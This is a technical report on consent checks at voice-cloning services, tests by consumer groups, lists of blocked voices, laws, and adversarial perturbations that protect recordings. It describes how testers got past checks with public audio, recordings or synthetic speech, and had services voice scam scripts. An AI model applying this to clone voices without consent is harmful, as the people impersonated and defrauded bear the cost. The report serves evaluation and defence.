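| Alania-2, instant | Zero-shot | 3–30 s | User states that the speaker agrees | November 2026 |
| Speechify, website | Zero-shot | 5–60 s | Tick-box, and a script that the software does not check | July 2026 |
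| Speechify, API | Zero-shot | 10–30 s | Reading of a new phrase, matched to the sample | September 2026 |
| ElevenLabs, instant | Zero-shot | 1–5 min | User must have the rights to the voice | April 2026 |
| Alania-2, professional | Fine-tuned | 1–5 min | User's statement, and a reading matched to the recordings | November 2026 |
| ElevenLabs, professional | Fine-tuned | 30 min–3 h | Reading matched to the recordings | April 2026 |

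Some of these lengths are advice and others are limits. PatientDesk AI accepts 3 seconds but recommends 20 to 30. ElevenLabs says in *How many voice samples should I upload for Instant Voice Cloning?* that some users got excellent clones from 30 seconds of audio while others got worse ones from ten minutes. It adds that audio beyond two or three minutes brings little improvement and can make the clone less stable. This fits the length experiments, where instant clones improved little after the first half minute. For someone trying to copy a stranger's voice, the shortest sample a service accepts matters more than the length it recommends.

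At PatientDesk AI and ElevenLabs, the strictest check is on the product that needs the most audio, the professional clone. Saygili and colleagues explain that they want the voice's owner present because a professional clone reproduces the voice closely. But Barrington and colleagues found that ElevenLabs' instant clones can fool listeners too. The longer sample for a professional clone is also harder to collect without the speaker's help, so it is already some evidence that the speaker cooperated. An instant clone's sample is no such evidence, yet for these clones the companies rely on the user's word.

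Convenience probably explains part of the difference. ElevenLabs advertises instant clones that are ready in seconds, and a reading test would slow down people who only want to try the product. Someone who has uploaded half an hour of speech and will wait two to four hours for the result is unlikely to mind reading one more sentence.

ElevenLabs' advertising makes its protection sound broader than it is. The company calls its live reading Voice Captcha and tells customers that "Only you can authorize your clone". Further down the same page, it says that professional clones require the Captcha but mentions no requirement for instant ones.

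Speechify's API is the exception. It accepts speech samples as short as 10 seconds but still requires a reading in the same voice, so a strict check is practical for short samples. PatientDesk AI says it plans to add live verification to its instant clones.

### How a live reading works

The check on Alania-2's professional clones is the best documented of these. The speaker opens a web page and sees a Turkish sentence, which the software picks at random from about three million combinations. The sentence expires after 15 minutes. The speaker reads it aloud, and Duyu, the company's speech recogniser, has to recognise the words. The software then compares the speaker embedding of the reading with the recordings the customer uploaded, and the similarity has to reach 0.45.

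An old recording of the speaker will almost never contain the required sentence, and customers can't read it for the speaker because their voices would not match. In a live test, a different person's reading scored 0.20, and the software rejected it within three seconds.

Saygili and colleagues tested the threshold on recordings of 13 people who had agreed to take part. They compared 84 pairs of recordings from the same person and 2,460 pairs from two different people. They report that at 0.45 the check rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of impostor pairs.

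The test is too small to support the 0.5%. One rejection among 84 pairs would be 1.2%, so the figure can't come from simply counting rejections among those pairs, and Saygili and colleagues do not explain how they calculated it. Even if the check had rejected none of the 84, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%.

The impostor figure corresponds to 11 errors in 2,460 comparisons. But 13 people can form only 78 pairings, so each pairing accounts for about 30 comparisons on average. One or two pairings of people with similar voices could have produced all 11 errors. A customer's brother or sister might pass far more often than the average of about one impostor in 220.

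The two error rates are nearly equal, which suits a comparison of systems better than a consent check. A genuine speaker who fails spends another minute reading a new sentence, but an impostor who passes gets a close copy of someone's voice, which is a good reason to raise the threshold and turn away more genuine speakers. The verifier that Hong and colleagues used accepted 0.01% of ordinary impostors, one forty-fifth of the rate here.

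PatientDesk AI's API also refuses to synthesise any sentence that is waiting to be read for the check, so nobody can use the company's own instant clones to read it. Those clones averaged a similarity of 0.56 with only 5 seconds of reference audio, so without this rule the average clone would pass if the check uses the same kind of embedding as those tests. The rule does not block speech made with other companies' software.

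The check also collects sensitive data. PatientDesk AI asks for separate consent to the voice comparison, computes the embeddings in memory without storing them, and deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training. Speechify instead keeps the recording of the reading as evidence that the speaker agreed. This would help settle a later dispute, but it also means the company holds another sample of the person's voice.

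Other companies ask for different kinds of proof:

- **ElevenLabs** gives professional customers 10 seconds to read a prompt and compares the voice with their upload, according to ElevenLabs' *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice*, an older post. They get five attempts before they have to ask staff to verify them by hand.
- **Microsoft** requires a recorded statement for its "personal voice" product, in which the speaker acknowledges that the customer will create and use their voice. The documentation that Microsoft had online in May 2026 lets customers supply a recording made in advance.
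- **D-ID**, which makes talking video avatars, requires a webcam recording in which the person reads a changing passcode. D-ID's *What is the consent process for creating an Express Avatar* adds face recognition, a check of the words and a comparison of the voice.

Allowing several attempts makes a check easier to pass. If a check let through 0.45% of impostors per attempt, as in PatientDesk AI's test, and the attempts were independent, about 2.2% would get through within five attempts. The real figure would be lower because one person's attempts resemble each other.

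Microsoft's statement has one advantage over a random sentence: the speaker acknowledges who will use the voice. Someone who reads a random sentence for PatientDesk AI shows that they were present, but they may not have understood what it was for. However, Microsoft publishes the wording in advance and accepts a recorded file, so its statement doesn't show that the speaker was present when the customer made the clone.

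*Voice Cloning with Consent*, a proposal from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, would have the speaker name the cloning model and give consent, then say a sentence nobody had used before, directly into a microphone. Hugging Face wants the consent to be specific to one occasion. D-ID, by contrast, lets customers reuse a recorded consent for later avatars.

### The Consumer Reports assessment

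In June 2024, the investigative news outlet Proof examined eight popular cloning platforms and concluded that most made "little or no attempt" to ensure that people had consented to having their voices cloned. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published letters to cloning companies in which Senator Maggie Hassan quotes this finding.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published its own assessment in March 2025. Brookman (2025) describes the method in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The organisation picked six companies that offered free or cheap tools and whose safeguards ranged from weak to fairly strong. Its researchers then tried to clone an employee's voice with each company's tool, using only public audio.

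They easily succeeded on four. The table also shows what each company learned about its customers, based on Brookman's account and prices NBC Miami reported.

| Product, March 2025 | Consent check | What the customer had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | Payment of $5 |
| Speechify | Self-attestation | Name, email or both |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Name, email or both |
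| Lovo | Self-attestation | Name, email or both |
| Descript | Reading of a set consent statement | Name, email or both |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | Payment of $1 |

Both technical checks had gaps. Synthetic speech could pass Descript's, and Resemble AI's failed to tell a live speaker from a recording. The investigators did not find the resulting Resemble AI clone "compelling", according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

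Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* says that four companies took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC reported that five had safeguards that were easy to bypass. Its count was higher because it included Resemble AI, which had a check that failed in practice. NBC called Descript's check "somewhat" effective.

A consent check tries to prevent a clone, and payment details help investigators trace whoever made one. Of the six companies, only Resemble AI required both a technical check and payment. Descript's check was better, but the company could have given police little more than a name and an email address, either of which could be false. Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect customers' credit card details and have the speaker record a unique script.

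The test used publicly available audio of an employee on six hand-picked services. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that some companies did not answer the organisation's questions and that part of the information came from the companies. One successful clone proves that a check can fail, so the main finding is sound. The test can't show how often each check fails or how many casual users it deters.

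Resemble AI told NBC that it had "implemented robust safeguards to prevent the creation of deepfakes". This statement does not address the finding that a recording could be used in place of a live speaker.

### What has changed since

Sixteen months later, the Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify again, with students from the law school at the University of California, Los Angeles. They opened accounts on the free and paid products and cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed theirs. The website now showed a script for the speaker to read, but the software did not check that the recording matched it, and users could upload a file instead. The only other check was the tick-box.

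The testers then had the voices read typical scam scripts, including one in which a frightened grandchild asks for bail money, and the service generated all of them. They also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and reproduced the New Hampshire robocall. The complaint is advocacy and covers only one company, but a regulator could easily check its central claim.

Speechify changed its API soon after the complaint, which is dated 27 July 2026. Until then, a customer who wanted to clone a voice had to send only the speaker's name and email address. On 13 August, Speechify announced that it would switch this method off. On 16 August, according to Speechify's *API*, the company began comparing the voice in the consent recording with the voice in the sample. Before that, an account holder could read the consent phrase on the speaker's behalf.

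Speechify switched off the old method for every customer on 23 September. It normally gives twelve months' notice, but according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, it moved faster because unverified cloning was "a safety liability". The document does not mention the complaint. The timing suggests a connection, but the company could have been building the new check for months.

In the new system, the software issues a single-use phrase that soon expires. The speaker reads it, and the software checks the words and compares the voice with the sample. Every retry needs a new phrase. The design is much like PatientDesk AI's, but Speechify's documentation gives no threshold or error rates, so it is hard to judge how well the comparison works.

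Voices that customers cloned under the old rules still work, including any made without the speaker's knowledge. The documentation covers only the API, whereas the complaint's testers used the website, so it doesn't show that the website has improved.

Speechify and ElevenLabs have moved in opposite directions on payment. Speechify's cloning was free when Consumer Reports tested it, but the company now limits cloning through its API to paid plans (*Voice cloning consent*). ElevenLabs charged $5 in March 2025, but by April 2026 it was advertising instant clones on a free plan with "No credit card required". Fora Soft (2026), a software consultancy, lists instant cloning under a $6-a-month plan as of November, so the free offer may not have lasted.

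In April 2026, Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo and other companies how they verify that a speaker has agreed, and whether they require audio recorded in real time. She also asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, how many of those it caught only after the clone existed, and what share of attempts to clone the public figures on its "no-go voices" list it blocks. Outside testers can show that it is possible to get past a check, but only the companies have the records to show how often this happens.

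### Models that developers held back

Some developers have tried to prevent impersonation by limiting who can use a model. Claburn reported in The Register in March 2025 that Microsoft had not released VALL-E 2 because of the risk of misuse.

In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that needed a 15-second sample to clone a voice, and gave access only to a small group of partners. OpenAI argued in the announcement that any wide release of such technology should come with a way to verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice. Two years later, its API reference included *Voice Consents*, a set of commands for creating, retrieving and deleting records of consent, though the commands don't show how thoroughly the company checks the recordings behind those records.

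Microsoft openly published VibeVoice, a model for long conversations between several voices, in August 2025. It took the code down in early September, saying that people had used the model in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. Other people had already copied the files, and Microsoft had no way to recall them.

In July 2025, Kyutai, a French research laboratory, published a text-to-speech model but withheld the encoder, the component that turns a recording into a description of the voice. Users could therefore choose from a library of voices but could not add a stranger's. In January 2026, the laboratory released a smaller model, Pocket TTS, that could clone voices.

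On 6 August 2026, Speechify opened its more advanced simba-3.2 model to cloned voices, but staff had to approve each voice "while we evaluate stronger safeguards". Customers could still clone voices on its older models without approval, so the restriction did more to limit access to the best clones than to protect people from being copied. A few weeks later, Speechify dropped the approvals and opened cloning on simba-3.2 to every customer.

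These restrictions delayed access to particular models, and it is hard to tell whether they prevented any fraud. A fraudster who could not get access to Voice Engine in 2024 could use ElevenLabs, as the maker of the Biden robocall had done two months before OpenAI's announcement.

### Models that run on the user's own machine

A consent check works only if someone other than the user runs the software. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and clone a voice on their own computer, without any company receiving the sample or the request. Developers can attach a licence that forbids cloning without permission, but they usually can't tell who breaks it.

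Hugging Face's proposed check would work only if the model's host keeps it in place, because someone with their own copy could leave it out. The check is therefore most useful for public demonstrations, where visitors use a copy that someone else controls. Hugging Face also warns that another text-to-speech system could produce the required sentence.

Alania-2 shows how little one company's precautions can achieve. PatientDesk AI does not release the model's weights, and it requires a live reading for professional clones. But it generated most of the model's training speech with VoxCPM2, whose weights are public. The larger model that beat Alania-2 at cloning from English recordings was also a version of VoxCPM2. Someone who fails PatientDesk AI's check can use a public model that is at least as capable in some respects.

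There are many other such models, including most of those in RVCBench.

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, told The Register that open-source software complicates matters but that it is still worth pushing American companies to do better. The robocall case supports her view. Paul Carpenter used a quick, cheap commercial website, and someone looking for a tool that easy might not have bothered to install a model. Checks on commercial services would still stop people like that, though fewer of them as local software becomes easier to use.

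### What the law requires

Several laws require a speaker's consent to a voice clone, but none of the laws below requires a cloning service to verify that consent with a check such as a live reading.

US federal law did not specifically prohibit cloning someone's voice with AI without their consent when Consumer Reports published *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025). The FTC had banned the impersonation of government officials and businesses. In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*, Consumer Reports asked the agency to resume work on a rule to protect individuals as well. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give people rights over digital copies of their voice, was still in Congress in November 2026, according to Fora Soft.

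State laws go further on consent. Bloomberg Government's *State Privacy Laws Poised to Fight Unauthorized Voice Cloning* argues that Illinois's biometric data law, which covers voiceprints, could give residents a remedy against cloning without permission. It says Washington State similarly bars companies from collecting biometric data without consent unless they need it to provide a service the person has requested. The Consumer Federation of America also relies on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law against unauthorised AI impersonation, and on the digital forgery laws of Pennsylvania and Washington.

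Under laws like these, a service that accepts a tick-box may still be liable if the user lied about having consent. This gives companies a reason to verify consent, but the laws don't specify how.

Courts are beginning to work out how large that liability is. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two professional voice actors, sued Lovo for cloning and selling their voices without consent. A federal court in New York issued a decision in July 2025. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) describes it as an interplay of contract and intellectual property law. The case concerns the rights of people whose voices were copied, and a ruling for the actors would not by itself establish what check other services should run.

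China's rules on synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023, address the service more directly. A provider of voice-editing tools must verify its users' real identities and prompt them to inform the person whose voice they edit and to get that person's separate consent. The provider therefore has to know who made a clone, but on consent it only has to remind the user.

European law comes closer to a duty to verify. Under Article 7 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that relies on consent to process personal data must be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. A tick-box completed by someone else is weak evidence of consent, and a recorded reading in the speaker's own voice is much better. But the regulation doesn't prescribe a method, and this requirement applies only where consent is the legal basis.

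Legislatures can require specific technical measures, as California did in its AI Transparency Act. Speechify cites the act as the reason for its public tool that checks whether a recording contains the company's watermark. The tool helps people identify a clone after someone has made it, but it doesn't establish whether the speaker agreed to be cloned.

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In its complaint, the Consumer Federation of America argues that cloning with self-attestation meets this test because people whose voices are copied never deal with the company and have no chance to object. If the FTC or a court agreed, services would in effect have to verify consent without any new legislation.

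The complaint also argues that Speechify's unchecked script was deceptive because customers would assume it protected them. That argument is narrower, and it is awkward because it would penalise a company for a check that doesn't work but let the company comply by removing the check and admitting that it had none.

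## What a consent check can prove

When a cloning service keeps a recording of someone reading a consent sentence, that recording is evidence of consent only if four claims are true:

- Match: the consent recording and the sample contain the same person's voice.
- Presence: a live person spoke the sentence there and then, so the recording did not come from an old file or a speech generator.
- Ownership: the speaker is the person whose voice the customer wants to clone, and not someone who sounds similar.
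- Agreement: the owner knew what the customer would do with the clone and accepted it.

The table shows how far four common kinds of check support each claim.

| Check | Match | Presence | Ownership | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | None | None | None | The user's word |
| Fixed spoken statement | Good, if software compares the voices | None, as an old recording would do | Only through the match | Good, if the wording names the use |
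| Live reading | Good, if software compares the voices | Good against old recordings, poor against clones | Only through the match | Only if the sentence mentions cloning |
| Identity document | None | None | Gives a name, but no link to the voice | None |

Self-attestation on Speechify's website is a tick-box and a space for a name. The Consumer Federation of America points out that customers can type any name, including the name of the person whose voice they are cloning, and can use a different one for every voice. A false statement may still matter in court, and PatientDesk AI stores the user's statement with each voice.

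An identity document has a name and a photograph but no record of the holder's voice. A service can use it to identify the customer, but the customer is often not the speaker, as when a publisher clones a narrator's voice. To connect the document to the voice, the service could film the holder reading the sentence and compare their face with the photograph. Alternatively, the voice's owner could confirm the request from their own account, as the Consumer Federation of America suggests.

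Services test the speaker's agreement least. Hugging Face's example sentences name the cloning model but not the customer or the purpose, and anyone who passes the check in its demo can then type any text for the clone to read. A sentence that mentions cloning is still useful, because a fraudster could use a pretext to get someone to read a harmless one. One reader of the proposal described near strangers asking for random recordings of the reader's voice. Another replied that it would be much harder to trick someone into reading a sentence that explicitly consents to cloning.

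### When the sample is as short as the statement

Hugging Face's proposed consent statement is about 20 words long and takes around eight seconds to say. Because some systems can clone a voice from a single sentence, its designers use the consent recording as the sample for cloning. No comparison is needed to show that the consenting voice is the one being cloned, since there is only one recording.

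The claim that the speaker was present has become hard to support. When cloning took hours of speech, a stranger with a short clip could not say a new sentence in the speaker's voice when asked, so a matching answer was good evidence that the speaker was there. If eight seconds of speech are enough, a matching answer shows only that either the speaker was there or the customer has a clip of them, and the customer has already uploaded a clip as the sample.

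Asking the speaker to read an unpredictable sentence rules out old recordings but not synthetic speech. PatientDesk AI refuses to synthesise its own test sentences, but that does not stop other services, or models on people's own computers, from doing so.

PatientDesk AI's own thresholds suggest that its consent check may be only a small obstacle to a cloned voice. When Saygili and colleagues generated training speech for Alania-2, they normally kept a synthetic clip only if its similarity to the voice it copied was at least 0.45. A consent reading needs the same score to pass. If both scores come from the same embedding model, a live reading doesn't have to be any closer to the speaker's voice than a synthetic clip that was good enough to keep.

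A clone may score higher than the person it copies, as clones did on MiniMax's Chinese test, probably because it also reproduces the sound of the room and microphone in its sample. An honest speaker may score lower if they read the consent sentence in a different room from the one where they recorded the sample.

Short samples also make it more likely that two recordings of the same person won't match, because a few seconds usually capture one mood and one way of speaking. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten female voice actors each read the same text in five character styles. The equal error rate was 2.60% when the software compared recordings in the same style and 25.10% when the styles differed. Most customers are not actors, but someone who uploads a lively podcast clip and then reads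 a sentence flatly faces a milder version of this problem.

### Ten thousand honest users and a hundred impostors

Published error rates can illustrate how much clones could change the value of a live reading. The rates come from different systems, so this example does not forecast results for any service. Suppose 10,000 honest customers and 100 impostors take the test.

At the 0.5% false rejection rate that Saygili and colleagues report, the check would refuse 50 of the honest customers. At the reported false acceptance rate of 0.45%, it would accept about 0.5 impostors if they all read in their own voices. If they used clones, and the check accepted these as often as the verifier in Hong and colleagues' study did, it would accept between 43 and 83.

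The weight of a pass as evidence of presence depends on how much more often it happens when the speaker is there:

$$R=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{speaker present})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{speaker absent})}$$

*R*, the pass rate of genuine applicants divided by that of impostors, is 0.995/0.0045, or about 221, when impostors use their own voices. It falls to between 1.2 and 2.3 when they use clones. If *R* were 1, a pass would carry no information. Before the check, about one applicant in 100 is an impostor. Among those who pass, the figure would be one in 22,000 if the impostors used their own voices, but between one in 230 and one in 120 if they used clones.

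The true number of successful clones could be higher or lower. PatientDesk AI's check accepts ordinary impostors 45 times as often as the verifier in the Hong study did, so it would probably accept more clones of the same quality. But the clones in that study were each made from 20 minutes of speech, and clones made from eight seconds would probably be worse.

The 50 refusals are also uncertain, because a test with 84 genuine pairs can't rule out a false rejection rate of 3.5%, which would mean 350 refusals. The false rejection rate also counts only refusals for a voice mismatch. Speechify has separate error messages for a misread phrase and for a recording with silence or too little speech, and honest speakers can get either one.

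An anti-spoofing detector would strengthen the claim that the speaker was present, but at the 24.84% error rate that Hong and colleagues measured on unfamiliar cloning systems, it would refuse nearly 2,500 honest customers. If its errors were independent of the verifier's, between 11 and 21 clones would still pass.

### Lists of protected voices

A service can also refuse to clone particular people's voices, whatever the customer says about consent. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes a safeguard meant to detect and block clones that sound like prominent public figures. The safeguard covers hundreds of politicians and celebrities, according to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections*.

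A consent check compares an upload with one recording, whereas a list compares it with every voice on it, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If *p* is the false acceptance rate for one comparison and *N* the number of names, the chance of wrongly flagging someone who is not on the list is

$$P(\text{wrong flag})=1-(1-p)^N$$

At PatientDesk AI's error rate of 0.45% per comparison, a list of 1,000 names would wrongly flag about 99% of uploads. At 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about 10%. Keeping wrong flags to 1% of uploads would require a rate of about one in 100,000.

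The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, so that an upload that resembles one listed voice is no more likely than any other upload to resemble a second. Kato's data show that this assumption can be far wrong. Kato gathered about 63 hours of speech from 1,168 Japanese voice actors and cut it into clips of three to four seconds. Software then compared clips of 65 freelance actors with a list of about 1,100 other actors, so every match was false.

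An ECAPA-TDNN model trained on a mainly English collection flagged 48.9% of these clips. On average, it matched each clip to 3.9 of the listed actors, or about 0.35% of the list, which is close to PatientDesk AI's rate. If errors at that rate were independent, the model would have flagged 98% of the clips. The actual share was half that because the false matches were concentrated on some voices. The 99% in the calculation is therefore probably too high, but a service still could not refuse half its customers.

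A model with the same design but trained on Japanese voice actors did much better, flagging 17.5% of the clips. Kato also measured how often each model gave the wrong name for a clip of someone on the list. The mainly English model's error rate was 7.0% with 100 actors on the list and 13.3% with all 1,168, compared with 1.0% and 2.7% for the model trained on voice actors. The mainly English model also misidentified women far more often than men (24.5% against 6.3%), a gap that disappeared with the other model.

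A stricter threshold flags fewer people who are not on the list but misses more of those who are. In another test, Kato used a list of about 495 actors and a threshold that flagged 1% of clips from people not on the list. The model trained on voice actors correctly identified 47.4% of genuine clips from listed actors, and the one trained mainly on English identified 11.7%.

Voice actors are a hard case, since they perform in many styles and their trained voices resemble one another. Politicians mostly speak as themselves, and customers often upload more than four seconds, so ElevenLabs' list may work much better than these figures suggest, though its help page gives no error rates. Kato concludes that similarity scores are suitable for selecting recordings for human review but not for automatic penalties. Human reviewers may also struggle, since in a preliminary survey that Kato cites, 56%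 of a performer's regular viewers accepted a different person's voice as the performer's.

Lists of blocked voices also protect only the people on them. OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports on a British non-profit's attempts to clone eight politicians' voices with six tools. ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians but not all of the others. Such a list would not include the son of Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) recounts how Schildhorn almost wired money after a call in his son's voice, a case he described to a Senate panel in 2023.

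Adding everyone would not work. With a million names and a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, the average upload would match about 100 strangers.

### Whether a partial check is worth having

Supporters of consent checks accept that some people will get past them. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* quotes the Consumer Reports assessment that "imperfect safeguards are better than none". A check slows down someone acting on impulse and leaves records for investigators. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that ElevenLabs' own classifier rated a cleaned-up copy of the Biden robocall audio an 84% match with its technology, and that the company banned the account. ElevenLabs' elections update says that all cloning customers must give contact and payment details, but the free plan the company advertised in April 2026 needed no credit card.

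The best reply to this comes from a reader of Hugging Face's proposal, who called the problem a "Catch-22" because checks strict enough to prevent misuse would probably stifle developers, and checks loose enough to spare developers would probably not prevent misuse. The reader also doubted that one country's laws could reach a user in another. Switching to another system takes little time, since one of the open systems that Hong and colleagues used needs about ten minutes of training per voice.

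Critics also argue that checks burden honest users while determined abusers go elsewhere. The Consumer Federation of America answers that honest users lose only what its complaint calls "marginal convenience", while the people harmed by a clone are not customers. In the example above, a one-minute reading would take the 10,000 honest customers about 167 hours in total, and most of those refused could try again. That is a small burden, except for customers who cannot read aloud.

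In 2024 the FTC said it had learned from robocalls that it can be more effective by "going upstream", towards the companies that supply the tools. That is a reason to put the burden on companies even though some users will go elsewhere. The FTC added that AI companies whose products could be misused may be liable in some circumstances if they have no guardrails. It had just judged a competition for ways to prevent harm from voice cloning, but it still saw "no silver bullet".

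Most of the 43 to 83 clones that pass in the example add little harm, so they are not a strong argument against checks. Anyone who can make a clone good enough to pass already has a clone of the victim and hardly needs the service. The check mainly affects people who have no other cloning tool, and a tick-box would not stop them at all. To settle whether checks are worthwhile, we would need to know how many impostors are in that group.

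An impostor who passes the check can still do extra harm. The service's fine-tuned clone may be much closer to the victim's voice than whatever the impostor used to pass, as fine-tuned clones were in Alania-2's tests. The impostor would also leave a false record, because Speechify keeps each reading as proof of consent, and one made with a clone would appear to show the victim agreeing. The record includes the speaker's name, but the new procedure no longer asks for an email address where the company could reach them.

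### People who cannot read the sentence

A live reading excludes some of the people with the best reasons to clone a voice. OpenAI's suggested uses for Voice Engine include helping people who cannot speak and recreating the voices of patients with sudden or gradual voice loss (The Decoder, *A 15-second voice sample is all OpenAI’s Voice Engine needs*). Needing only a short sample helps these people, because a few old videos may be all that remains of the voice.

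Such patients can often support the ownership and agreement claims with an identity document and a typed statement. They can't support match and presence, the claims that a live reading tests. Someone who has lost all speech would get Speechify's error for an unusable recording, for which the company advises recording again. Someone whose voice has changed would get the error for a different speaker. For that error, the company advises that the person consenting must be the person being cloned, a requirement this patient already meets.

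A person who expects to lose their voice could record their consent beforehand, and the service could accept the recording later, but someone who loses their voice suddenly would not have that chance. OpenAI required its early partners to get explicit permission from the original speaker and did not allow them to let users create their own voices. That arrangement relies on a known organisation, such as a hospital, to vouch for the patient, so it suits a small programme better than a website open to everyone.

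A dead person cannot record a reading for a consent check. The Consumer Federation of America objects to Speechify marketing that invites customers to sample a loved one's voice, because it encourages cloning without the owner's consent. The same offer would appeal to someone with a few voicemails from a dead parent. Written permission from the parent would support the claim that the parent agreed. Without it, the service would have to decide whether relatives may agree on the parent's behalf, and what to do if the relatives disagree.

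Impostors could also claim any exception to the reading, so anyone requesting one would need to provide stronger evidence in place of the voice. If few enough people ask, staff could examine patients' documents by hand, as ElevenLabs' staff already do for professional customers who fail the reading.

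## Protective perturbations in their designers' tests

Unlike a consent check, which protects people only on services that run it, a protective perturbation doesn't require the service's cooperation. Some perturbations make the clone's speech unintelligible as well as unlike the speaker's.

### How software computes the change

Most protective perturbations target the encoder, the part of a cloning system that computes the speaker embedding. Small, carefully chosen changes to a neural network's input can greatly change its output, and researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. A five-second clip at 16,000 samples a second contains 80,000 numbers. If each one shifts slightly in the direction that moves the embedding most, the small effects add up to a large one.

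Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, writes the aim as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\min_{\delta}\; S\big(x_0,\;G(x+\delta,\,c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(x+\delta,\,x)\le H_{\max}$$

Here *x* is the recording, δ is the change, and *G*(*x* + δ, *c*) is a clone that speaks the text *c* in the voice taken from the altered recording. *S* is the clone's similarity to *x*₀, another genuine recording of the speaker. *H* measures how different the altered recording sounds from the original, and *H*<sub>max</sub> is the largest difference the designer will accept.

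Designers seldom solve this directly. They don't know which cloning system a stranger will use, and calculating through a whole cloning system is slow and sometimes infeasible. They work on the encoder's output instead:

1. Compute the embedding of the original recording.
2. Pick a target, usually the embedding of someone with a very different voice.
3. Add a small change to the recording and compute the new embedding.
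4. Calculate how each part of the change should move to bring the new embedding closer to the target.
5. Adjust the change, cut back whatever has become too audible, and repeat from step 3.

Suppose the speaker's embedding is (2, 1, 2) and the target's is (2, −2, 1), so the cosine between them is 0.44. If the altered recording has the embedding (2, −1, 1), its cosine is 0.68 with the speaker and 0.95 with the target. A system that clones from this recording would produce a voice much closer to the target's than to the speaker's.

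Some designers leave out the target and push the embedding away from the speaker. Xu tried both, and software that predicts listeners' ratings scored the protected audio higher with a target on all four cloning models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *E2E-VGuard*, also got less noise with a target. But their clones, made by fine-tuning on protected speech, resembled the speaker more with a target (similarities of 0.229 to 0.442) than without one (0.082 to 0.155).

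### Hiding the change

A loud sound makes the ear less sensitive to quieter sounds near it in pitch. This effect, called frequency masking, lets designers hide a faint hiss beside a strong component of the voice. Software known as a psychoacoustic model estimates how loud the hidden sound could be at each frequency before a listener would notice it. Zhang and colleagues turn that threshold into a penalty:

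$$L=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\max\big(0,\;p(f)-\theta(f)\big)$$

*F* is the number of frequencies, *p*(*f*) is the strength of the change at frequency *f*, and θ(*f*) is the masking threshold there. If the threshold is 30 decibels, a 25-decibel change adds nothing to the sum and a 36-decibel change adds 6.

The penalty competes with the aim of misleading the encoder, so the designer must choose its weight. Xu varied the weight in AntiFake, a 2023 method, and cloned from the protected speech with FreeVC, an open voice-conversion model. With a heavy penalty, the protected audio had a predicted quality of 3.80 out of 5, but a verifier rejected only 3.3% of the clones. With a tenth of that penalty, the verifier rejected 95.0%, but the quality fell to 1.57.

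Xu's own method replaces the penalty with fixed limits. Sounds that listeners could not hear in the original may rise only as far as the masking threshold, and audible ones may change by at most 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. After every round, the software cuts back anything beyond those limits, so the calculation doesn't have to balance two aims. On FreeVC, the method had a quality score of 3.80 and a rejection rate of 98.8%.

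### From one cloning model to many

*Defending Your Voice* (2020) describes the first known attempt to use adversarial examples against voice conversion. Its method, now usually called Attack-VC, misled two conversion models. In later tests by other teams, its noise was nearly inaudible but gave weak protection against models it was not designed for. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that audio protected with Attack-VC kept a similarity of 0.974 to the original. A model fine-tuned on the protected audio produced clones with a similarity of 0.525, not far below the 0.604 from unprotected speech.

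*AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) computes the protective change against several encoders at once. These encoders all learn to tell speakers apart, so a change that misleads several of them is more likely to mislead one the designer has never seen. AntiFake also asks users to rate how different other people's voices sound from their own, and combines those ratings with the embeddings to choose the target voice.

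The AntiFake team generated 60,000 clones with five systems, including ElevenLabs, and kept only those that passed speaker verification and sounded like the person. AntiFake protected against more than 95% of these. The selection makes the figure more convincing because it excludes clones that would have failed without protection.

VoiceGuard, also from 2023, applies the change directly to the sound wave and hides it with a psychoacoustic model. According to Xu, it runs 3,000 rounds to mislead the encoder and 1,500 more to make the change quieter.

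### Protecting against fine-tuned clones

These early methods aimed to block zero-shot cloning. Fine-tuning is harder to block because it adjusts the model itself, reducing the difference between the model's output and the person's recordings. SafeSpeech changes the recordings so that this difference is already small, which leaves the model little to learn. It also pushes the model's output towards random noise.

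Zhang and colleagues computed the SafeSpeech perturbation on one model, BERT-VITS2, and then fine-tuned five models on the protected speech. On BERT-VITS2, speaker similarity fell from 0.604 to 0.204, and the word error rate rose from 24.0% to 99.6%. AntiFake reduced similarity nearly as much, to 0.254, but clones made from its protected speech were much clearer, with a word error rate of 49.0%. SafeSpeech's main advantage was therefore that it made the clones harder to understand, which matters because a clear voice can still be useful to a fraudster even if it resembles nobody in particular.

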